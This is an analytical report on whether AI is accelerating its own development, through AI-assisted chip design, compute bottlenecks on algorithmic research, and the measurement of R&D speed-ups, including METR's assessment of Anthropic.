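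The university team has since repeated its experiments to answer these objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) now reports tests with 256 collection processes, up to twice the recommended number of training rounds, and designs for newer 7-nanometre technology. The team also started some runs from the pre-trained model Google released in 2024. Annealing and human experts still did better and used much less computing power. The team had also improved its annealing program, which found layouts up to 26 percent better than the earlier version did in the same time, using a quarter of the computing resources.

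Google's strongest comparisons come from a blind test in 2020, but licensing agreements prevent it from publishing the details. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Cheng and colleagues say that the data and code for the original study were still not fully available in November 2025. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Goldie and Mirhoseini developed AlphaChip and Andrew Kahng co-developed a competing method.

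AlphaChip was probably useful to Google, because the company's chip designers presumably wouldn't have used layouts that made such expensive products worse. But the public tests don't show that AlphaChip beats a well-tuned conventional method. If annealing or a commercial tool would have produced similar layouts, AlphaChip did little to speed up TPU development.

### Whether practice on old blocks helped with new ones

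AlphaChip's pre-training tests transfer, although only within chip layout. Before placing blocks for a new TPU, the system trains on blocks from earlier generations, such as memory controllers and network blocks. If it learns general principles of layout, it should place the new blocks better than a system without pre-training.

Goldie and colleagues report that pre-training AlphaChip on old blocks helped it place new ones, and that pre-training on more blocks improved its placements further. On Ariane, an open-source processor, an untrained AlphaChip took 48 hours to approach the quality that the pre-trained version reached in six. But the pre-training itself took 48 hours for the main results in the *Nature* paper. With that much pre-training and equal hardware throughout, placing one new block like Ariane would take 54 hours in total, compared with 48 without pre-training. Placing two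 would take 60 hours, compared with 96. Pre-training would therefore save time from the second block on, and companies design many blocks for each chip.

Cheng and colleagues accept that the original paper showed gains in speed and in the estimated cost that AlphaChip minimises, but point out that it didn't show that pre-training improved the final power, performance and area. Google wrote in its 2022 instructions for the public code that training from scratch gave results as good as, or better than, the published results with pre-training. Cheng and colleagues also ran pre-training experiments, but Google's claims still needed further confirmation afterwards. The evidence that transfer reduces the time needed to find a layout is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it improves the finished chip is weak.

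Transfer may also depend on how similar the pre-training blocks are to those in the new chip. Google released a version of AlphaChip pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, but The Decoder reports that Google advises outside users to pre-train on blocks from their own application. That would be unnecessary if pre-training on TPU blocks taught the system everything useful about layout. A better test would lay out the same new chip with three versions of the system, one pre-trained on similar blocks, one on very different blocks and one with no pre-training, and then compare the power, performance and area of the finished layouts.

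### OpenAI's results with general models

AlphaChip can only place components, but a language model can also work on the logic code, and the same model can write kernels and training software. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* reported improvements to Jalapeño and to AMD processors. The paper is the source of the claim that AI improved PPA by up to 14 percent.

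That figure applies to certain blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor, according to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). AMD's engineers had already optimised these blocks heavily. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL code, then used Synopsys's chip-design software to confirm that the circuits still did the same job and to compare their PPA. AMD included some of the changes in a chip it recently sent for manufacture and saved others for later versions. The gains were below 10 percent in blocks of AMD's next flagship general-purpose processor.

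An improvement to one block has a smaller effect on the whole chip. If a block takes up a tenth of the chip and shrinks by 14 percent, the chip shrinks by only 1.4 percent. Even a 14 percent gain in the whole chip's performance per dollar would equal only about four months of progress, assuming performance per dollar grows at its historical rate of about 1.5 times a year.

The effect on the speed of research may matter more. OpenAI estimates that the AMD project achieved in less than five months what would normally take about a year, so work on those blocks went at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. But the usual pace is itself an estimate. AMD could measure the effect properly by giving similar blocks to two teams of engineers, only one of which had the models.

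OpenAI started using its models on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025, when it had GPT-4o, a general model far weaker than today's. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less standard-cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder shrank by about as much without becoming slower. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13 percent in the chip's vector unit and about 10 percent in its matrix unit. Standard-cell area leaves out large memories, so the percentage reduction for the whole chip was smaller.

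This is stronger evidence of transfer than AlphaEvolve's 2025 rewrite of a TPU circuit, because Google's ordinary design tools independently found the same saving. A model that OpenAI hadn't built specifically for chip design contributed to the improvements, and the company's engineers confirmed them while testing the manufactured chip. It is less clear how many of the improvements human specialists would have found in the same time.

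OpenAI also credits AI with helping it get from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that this halved the typical time. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began to hire the team, and get about 16 months. Compared with the usual 18 to 24 months, nine months would make design 2 to 2.7 times as fast, but 16 months would make it only 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast. The usual figure may not include hiring, so the first comparison could be the fairer one. AI was only one possible reason for the speed. OpenAI also worked with Broadcom, an experienced chip company, and designed Jalapeño only to run language models.

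### Ricursive Intelligence and Ripple-65B

Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which says it optimises hardware, software and AI models together. Investors valued the company at $4 billion after its Series A funding round, according to 虎嗅网.

In late 2026, the company released Ripple-65B Preview, a general version of the private model behind its chip-design platform. All the results below come from the company itself.

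*Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that Ricursive Intelligence's model scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of how well agents complete tasks using a computer's command line. The best previous American model with freely available weights, Reflection Beam, scored 80.1. That lead is too small to mean much, but Ripple has only 65 billion weights, compared with Beam's 501 billion. Ricursive says the project cost $32 million, including experiments and failed ideas.

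The result shows that a small chip-design company can train a strong coding model. It doesn't show that the coding ability helps with chip design, because Ricursive reported no chip-design result for either version of the model. It also doesn't show transfer from chip design to coding. Ripple might code well because of what the company learned from chip design, or because its training data contained a lot of code.

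Ricursive could test this fairly directly by training two copies of a small model, one with extra software code and one with the same amount of other text, and comparing them on RTL design and verification. To measure transfer in the other direction, it could repeat the experiment with extra hardware code and test the copies on ordinary programming.

The announcement does describe how hardware influenced the model's design. Ricursive chose a relatively simple architecture that runs efficiently on Nvidia's chips, and used about 40 percent of their theoretical computing speed in training without writing special kernels. So far, Ricursive has fitted a model to chips that another company designed. To close the loop, it would have to use the model to design a better chip and then train a better model on that chip.

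Most of the efficiency gains Ricursive reports came from ordinary research on training. For models with 4 billion weights, its final recipe needed up to 16 times less compute than the public recipe it started from to reach similar performance on code. One change that had helped smaller models did not help at this size, and another helped only models this large. Both results fit the evidence that small experiments can give misleading results.

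### Whether better coding means better hardware design

Writing hardware code takes different skills from writing software, even though the two look similar. Circuits work in parallel, timing matters in every clock cycle, and engineers can't fix most faults in a finished chip with an update. Models' training data also includes far less hardware code than software, because chip companies keep most real designs private.

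OpenAI compared five of its models across 9,881 scored runs on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processor cores. One task was to make an existing core do more work per second, and the other was to write a core from a specification. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score at improving both cores. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra.

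All five models scored higher when they wrote a core from scratch, even though that should be harder. On a normalised scale, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged above 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. However, the models could leave out features such as performance counters and some additional instructions, and a core with fewer functions is easier to make fast. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what can be concluded from the scores, and says that future tests need stricter functional requirements, limits on area, and timing checks after physical synthesis.

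The improvement between models is consistent with transfer from general ability to hardware design, but OpenAI may also have trained the newer models on more hardware tasks. According to 虎嗅网, several startups now build practice environments where models learn chip design and sell these environments to AI companies. OpenAI is also working with Synopsys to train a specialised model, GPT-Synopsys, to use chip-design tools as a professional engineer would. OpenAI evidently expects direct training to add something that general ability doesn't provide.

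Benchmarks from outside the AI companies would help with this question. VerilogEval and CVDP, for example, test models' hardware code by simulating it. If the same models ranked similarly on these benchmarks and on TerminalBench, general coding scores would be a useful guide to hardware ability. But developers often improve training for both skills at once, so a correlation wouldn't prove that one skill caused the other. Researchers should also report design and verification scores separately, because a model could become much better at writing circuits without becoming better at finding errors in them, and verification would then limit the whole project.

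### From a better design to working chips

Jalapeño shows roughly how long an improvement takes to reach a data centre. The tape-out date below follows from Shan and colleagues' figure of 16 months.

| Time | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring and design work |
| Early 2025 | Engineers begin using GPT-4o on the design |
| About autumn 2025 | Tape-out |
| June 2026 | OpenAI announces the chip, with samples running models in the laboratory |
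| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes the first performance results |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |

By June, the samples ran at OpenAI's target speed and power for the final product. In August, the company was still working on the chip's software and testing whether the chip was ready for mass production. Deployment would start about 13 months after tape-out and about 22 months after the nine-month design phase began.

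These later steps limit how much the whole cycle speeds up when design gets faster. If AI shortened design from 18–24 months to nine, and the other steps still took 13, the cycle would fall from 31–37 months to 22. Design would be 2 to 2.7 times as fast, but the whole cycle would be only 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. Even if design were instant, the cycle would take 13 months.

Companies can release chips more often than this by working on several generations at once. OpenAI says its second chip is far along in development and its third is taking shape. But overlapping the work doesn't shorten the wait for any particular improvement. Google sent Trillium for manufacture in October 2022, and it was still the latest publicly available TPU in November 2024. A design improvement that came too late for Trillium therefore took more than two years to reach a public TPU.

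The delay also means that new chips are designed with help from older models. Jalapeño's early improvements came from GPT-4o, and whatever GPT-6.2 Astra can contribute will mostly appear in later chips. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving about threefold a year, it will improve about sevenfold during a 22-month hardware cycle.

Improvements that require changes to the factory take even longer. Forethought expects that once the quickest software gains run out, companies that want fast AI progress will turn first to chip designs that need no factory changes.

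Even after the first chips arrive, their effect on a company's total computing power grows slowly. OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt on Jalapeño as on the Nvidia systems it used for comparison. If Jalapeño did 1.7 times as much work per watt and replaced systems that use a tenth of OpenAI's inference electricity, total inference capacity would rise by about 7 percent.

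## From better chips back to better algorithms

More computing power can speed up algorithmic research by letting researchers run more and larger experiments, or letting a company run more AI researchers at once. New chips can also change which algorithms are worth developing, because a method that is slow on one chip may be fast on another. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI researchers need ever more experiments. If they do, better software cannot speed up its own improvement for long on a fixed stock of chips.

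### How companies divide their compute

AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs that produce their released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on cloud compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to final training runs for models it released or published from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The other 90 percent paid mainly for experiments, but also for synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

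Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these figures to repeat the estimate.

| Company and period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
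| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40 percent of its estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be at least 12.2 percent.

The percentages are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because the chips sit idle while researchers fix faults or wait for the next run. If a final run got twice as many calculations per dollar as experiments did, 10 percent of the spending would pay for 18 percent of the calculations.

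High spending on experiments suggests that companies find them valuable, but it doesn't directly show how much research would slow if they ran fewer. Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* estimates this by assuming that, in a competitive market, the share of a research budget that goes to compute equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute. They put that share at 59 to 75 percent and use 67 percent, which implies that doubling experimental compute would multiply research effort by about 1.6.

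From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute is 0.67, compute accounts for about three quarters of the growth in OpenAI's research effort. That would make the link from hardware to software very strong, but the estimate assumes that OpenAI divided its budget well and isn't based on a count of discoveries.

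### Two opposite estimates

An elasticity of 0.67 describes the effect of a small change in compute. To predict what happens when AI makes research labour a thousand times more plentiful, researchers also need to know how well labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity of substitution, σ, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

One can estimate σ by observing how companies react to prices. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 1, a company buys twice as much compute per researcher and splits its budget between the two as before. If σ is 2.58, it buys about six times as much, because experiments can easily replace researchers' time. If σ is zero, it buys no more compute per researcher, because each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments and has no use for more. Economists call two inputs substitutes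 if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, training compute from Epoch AI and chip prices from cloud rental rates. They got reliable wage data from DeepMind's financial accounts and OpenAI's early ones. For the other companies and years, they estimated wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

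The baseline model treats all research compute alike and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that many AI researchers could make up for scarce compute. The second model instead counts how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company can run. Its estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero means that AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

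The models give different results because they use different prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies devoted a growing share of their budgets to it, as they would if it could replace labour. But leading AI models grew so quickly that one experiment near their size became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on such experiments, which suggests that the experiments were essential.

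| Data or method | σ, all research compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. But with the different compute prices, the baseline estimate falls below 1, which would make compute and labour weak complements. That estimate is only about one standard error from 1, so it is also inconclusive.

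The data on research compute are the weakest. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was one third of its training compute in every year. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year imply that research compute was more than nine times the compute for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect σ if it were the same factor every year, but it would if the true ratio changed over time.

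The assumption is especially damaging for the second model, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run. The estimate of σ then comes almost entirely from changes in headcount, which also includes product and office staff.

Neither model is clearly better, and Whitfill and Wu reasonably don't conclude which is right. The baseline uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changes σ, which should not happen if the baseline is correct. Companies also bought more compute for reasons other than its price, such as new investment after a successful model, and these purchases can look like a response to prices in the calculation.

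### Experiments that could settle it

Besides their proposal to give researchers random compute budgets, Ho and Whitfill propose testing how well methods found in small runs work in large ones. If the methods usually transfer, researchers need fewer large experiments and compute is less of a bottleneck.

Randomly assigning compute budgets would measure only the effect of compute. To measure how well compute and labour substitute for each other, experimenters would also have to vary labour, for example with four groups: one with ordinary resources, one with ten times the compute, one with ten times as many AI agents, and one with both. If σ is 1, the combined gain equals the product of the separate gains. If compute and labour are complements, the combined gain is larger than that product, because extra compute or labour helps little without the other.

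Existing studies cover parts of this programme. Gundlach and colleagues used small models to measure how the value of several algorithms changes with scale, but they did not vary researchers' budgets. METR measured how agents' progress changed with spending in its NanoGPT runs, but every agent had the same number of chips available.

Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials. A year later, they co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Cunningham and others. The paper still says only that experimental compute "could be a bottleneck". It cites the two 2025 papers on this point but no trial, so probably no result had been published by September 2026.

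OpenAI came close to a natural experiment in August 2026, when it restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell 59 percent the following week. Allocation to other models rose 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. Compute evidently moves quickly to the next most useful work. To learn how much the restriction slowed research, OpenAI would also have to compare what the affected teams discovered before and after it, and it has not published that comparison.

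### Running more AI researchers

AI agents doing research need compute for inference, and this demand has grown quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, but it was at most 1 percent, since the final share can't exceed 100 percent. The share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.3 to 30 percent, which would affect the rest of OpenAI's research very differently.

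A 100-fold rise in six months means doubling about every 27 days. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found a similar growth rate in the value of researchers' agent use at OpenAI's public prices. A share of compute cannot keep doubling at this rate for long, because it would go from 1 percent to 100 percent in less than seven months.

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work in the research organisation. By October, they averaged 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These figures measure how long agents run, so a day spent on a bad idea counts as much as a day spent finding a good one. OpenAI cautions that its July adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

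The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that the increase coincided with greater use of agents and a large increase in compute. Agents may have set up experiments that people had no time for, or the extra chips may have allowed more experiments even without agents.

AI researchers and experiments compete for the same chips. If σ is 1 and AI does all the research, effort is proportional to

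*E*^γ × (*A* × *K*)^(1−γ),

where *E* is experimental compute, *K* is the compute that runs AI researchers, *A* is how efficiently they run, and γ is the elasticity with respect to experimental compute. With Ho and Whitfill's γ of about two thirds, effort is highest if the company uses a third of its research compute for AI researchers and the rest for experiments.

If the company then doubles its chips, it can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so research effort doubles. If it instead halves the compute each AI researcher needs, it can run twice as many researchers but no extra experiments, and effort rises by only 26 percent. A given percentage improvement in chips would therefore help algorithmic research about three times as much as the same improvement in inference software.

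### Chips that favour particular algorithms

More compute helps some algorithms more than others. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to the many parallel multiplications these methods required. Graphics processors, designed largely for video games, suited them very well. In 2012, Google researchers used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections, which learned to recognise cats. A year later, a team led from Stanford University trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics processors.

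The same effect can hold back an algorithm. Suppose a new architecture needs half as many calculations as the Transformer but uses today's chips only a fifth as efficiently. It takes 2.5 times as long to train, so researchers will probably drop it. Chip designers then see even more demand for Transformers and design the next chip to run them. Better chips therefore speed up research on established algorithms more than research on unusual ones.

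Companies can reduce this problem by designing chips and algorithms together, as they have done with low-precision numbers. An 8-bit number takes up half as much memory as a 16-bit one, and the circuit that multiplies it is smaller, so a chip can do more multiplications per second. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu assume 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers, about 1.5 times as many. That increase equals about a year of historical progress in performance per dollar.

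But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values, so a simple conversion would round many small numbers to zero. When DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s in 2024, it dealt with this by dividing the large tables of numbers into small blocks and giving each block its own scaling factor, so that the 256 values covered that block's range. It also added up the products at higher precision, because the chip's own running totals were not accurate enough. In DeepSeek's tests, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of its value in 16-bit training.

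These corrections took extra work on the H800, so DeepSeek recommended that future chips do the scaling themselves. Nvidia had already announced a similar feature for its next generation of chips, Blackwell. The H800's 8-bit circuits gave DeepSeek a reason to develop the training method, and methods like it gave chip designers a reason to support block scaling.

The speed-up came from both loops together. DeepSeek's method would have saved some memory but little calculation without the 8-bit circuits, which in turn would have been of little use for training without a suitable method. Crediting the whole gain to either hardware or algorithms would therefore overstate the strength of that loop.

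### Whether compute limits a software explosion

Whitfill and Wu work out how σ would affect software progress if AI took over research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, software keeps accelerating as long as the returns to research are above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the returns multiplied by 1 − γ must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, acceleration continues only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and then human researchers alone could have started an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

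With γ at two thirds, the middle case cuts every estimate of the returns to a third of its value. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its range from 3.21 to 1.07. None of their central estimates would then be high enough for a software explosion.

If σ is well below 1, faster chip progress speeds up algorithmic research, but slow chip progress also holds it back. Suppose compute is the only input limiting research. Ho and Whitfill estimate that software efficiency grows by 1.1 a year in logarithmic units and OpenAI's compute by 1.3, so the returns to compute would be 0.85. If OpenAI's budget then stopped growing, its compute would increase only as chips became cheaper, or about 1.5-fold a year. Software progress would gradually slow from threefold to about 1.4-fold a year, however many AI researchers the company ran. Software could get somewhat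 ahead of hardware, but further progress would then require new chips, which take years to design and install.

The compute bottleneck may take effect late. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. This ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions. The formula gives roughly 30-fold if compute and labour start with equal weight, but about 7.6-fold if compute has a weight of two thirds. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, the ceiling is twofold.

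Compute per researcher has grown enormously since 2014, which is also evidence against a low σ for compute in general. If each researcher could use only a fixed amount, most of the added compute would have been wasted, and companies would probably have stopped buying so much of it. This argument is much weaker for near-frontier experiments, because they needed more compute as the models grew.

Another reply, from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI might keep speeding them up on fixed hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this doesn't help. If a company uses a tenth of its compute for each leading model, it can run at most ten experiments of that size, no matter how efficient the algorithms are. After a tenfold gain in efficiency,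 repeating an old experiment takes a tenth of the compute, but the company also uses the gain to train a more capable model, and it then needs experiments near that new level. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether experiments have to be close to the scale of the largest model to be useful.

AI researchers could weaken the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of full size predicts the result of a full-size run, a company can test a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-size run. A constant advantage does not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but one that grew as AI improved could, because software progress would then increase the number of useful experiments a company could run without more chips.

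Companies with little compute provide some evidence that this is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that these companies are pushed to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, and credits DeepSeek with a more efficient attention mechanism and a new reinforcement-learning method. But it adds that companies with more compute can better test whether such ideas work at scale.

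The history of the largest advances supports the case for a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago team's literature review and small-scale tests, which found that these advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the most important gains depend on scale. However, both findings come from a period when compute was growing quickly.

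A company could also move compute into research from other uses, but this would help only once. Final training runs take about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so moving that tenth to experiments would increase the compute for experiments by only about 11 percent. Serving customers takes much more compute than final training runs do. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a projection of $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports a roughly threefold rise in the company's whole compute budget to $50 billion in 2026, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers, it could have roughly doubled its research compute, but it would have lost most of the revenue that helps to pay for more chips.

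## Whether a more capable model speeds up all AI research

A new model can bring wider gains than a new kernel or chip, because a company can use it in every feedback loop at once. How wide the gains are depends on whether the model is better at all kinds of AI research or mainly at a few.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, the ability to improve AI algorithms, from broad capability, the ability to do work that the wider economy values. Better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow capability helps to find the next algorithm. The software loop can therefore speed up even if models get no better at work such as managing a building site.

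Let *s* be the total strength of the software loop, meaning the percentage by which the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency increases when efficiency itself rises by 1 percent. Algorithmic progress accelerates if *s* is above 1. Broad capability accelerates only if

*s* + *e* > 1,

where *e* describes whether better algorithms are becoming more or less useful for broad work. It is the percentage change in the elasticity of broad capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, for each 1 percent gain in efficiency. If *s* is 1.3 and *e* is −0.4, the sum is 0.9. Algorithms then improve faster and faster while progress in broad capability slows down.

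For example, suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year and broad capability responds with an elasticity of 0.5. Broad capability then grows by about 73 percent a year. Now suppose algorithmic progress doubles its pace, so that efficiency grows ninefold a year, but the elasticity drops to 0.25. Broad capability still grows by about 73 percent a year, so someone who looked only at the wider economy would see no acceleration.

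Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticity could fall in this way if ordinary scaling is enough for models to surpass people at improving algorithms, but other work needs data that companies don't have. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and automatic checks make it easy to train models on them. A program can time a kernel or check a proof thousands of times a day and reward the model for each success, whereas finding out whether a business strategy was sound takes much longer. A narrow acceleration would therefore probably include mathematics and much of software engineering as well as AI algorithms.

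Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. Some AI research is also hard to check, such as deciding which architecture deserves a full-scale test. AI might therefore raise benchmark scores quickly without finding larger breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. But narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. While trying to raise a benchmark score, an AI might discover how to make models learn from very few examples and keep updating their weights during use, which would help with almost everything.

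### The 15 percent threshold

Whether the software loop sustains its own acceleration depends on how much each improvement in a model adds to research. To estimate this, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

*r* × *u* × *p* > 1.

Here *r* is the returns to research, *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and *p* is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7).

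They set *r* to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both grown about threefold a year. They set *p* to 6.5, the slope of the ECI against training compute across many models. With these values, *u* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

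They then compare this with a rough estimate of the actual gain. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

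A slope of 6.5 means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To reach the threshold, where the growth rate just holds steady, those points would have to double research effort. At 9 percent per point, they raise research effort by only about 48 percent. Research productivity would have had to grow nearly 12-fold over the 16 points to reach the threshold.

The 15 percent figure depends heavily on the returns to research. Tadepalli's interval for these returns, from 0.45 to 2.52, gives thresholds from about 34 percent down to 6 percent. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold is 8 percent, which the estimated gain of 9 percent would already exceed. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold recently because companies run many more AI agents, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold.

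The slope of 6.5 is uncertain too. It comes from differences in training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. Gundlach and colleagues found that the value of some algorithms depends on scale, which undermines this assumption. A single index also can't separate narrow from broad capability, so a point gained on general knowledge counts as much as one gained on research engineering. And the condition leaves out revenue and hardware, which could sustain an acceleration that the software loop couldn't sustain alone.

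The 9 percent figure probably overstates the average gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported fourfold increase very likely too high, and human labour is only one input to research. If labour counted for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour would only double that effort, a gain of about 4 percent per point. The figures also don't quite match, since staff gave the fourfold estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap to Opus 4.8.

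But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing.

They also suggest a way to estimate *u* without a survey. A 2023 comparison of training and inference implies that one more ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the increase in research effort. At 30 percent, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running them to reach the threshold. At 15 percent, even spending the whole budget would fall slightly short. No AI company publishes this share, and the comparison long predates today's research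 agents.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, measured acceleration more directly at one company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they saw results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

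METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

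When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier pace, which is the baseline for this figure, was about 36 percent faster than the data show, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes 1.4.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If this means 80 percent of the added speed, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase (from 1 to 1.9), and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

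The assessment gives no separate figures for pre-training, post-training or infrastructure, which is a serious gap for measuring transfer. An index of finished models would rise equally fast whether AI had greatly improved post-training alone or moderately improved both pre-training and post-training. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". People therefore still connect AI's work on the easier parts to the parts that matter most.

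Readers can't check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's main conclusions that it observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns, but Anthropic withheld the details that would show how well each kind of research is going.

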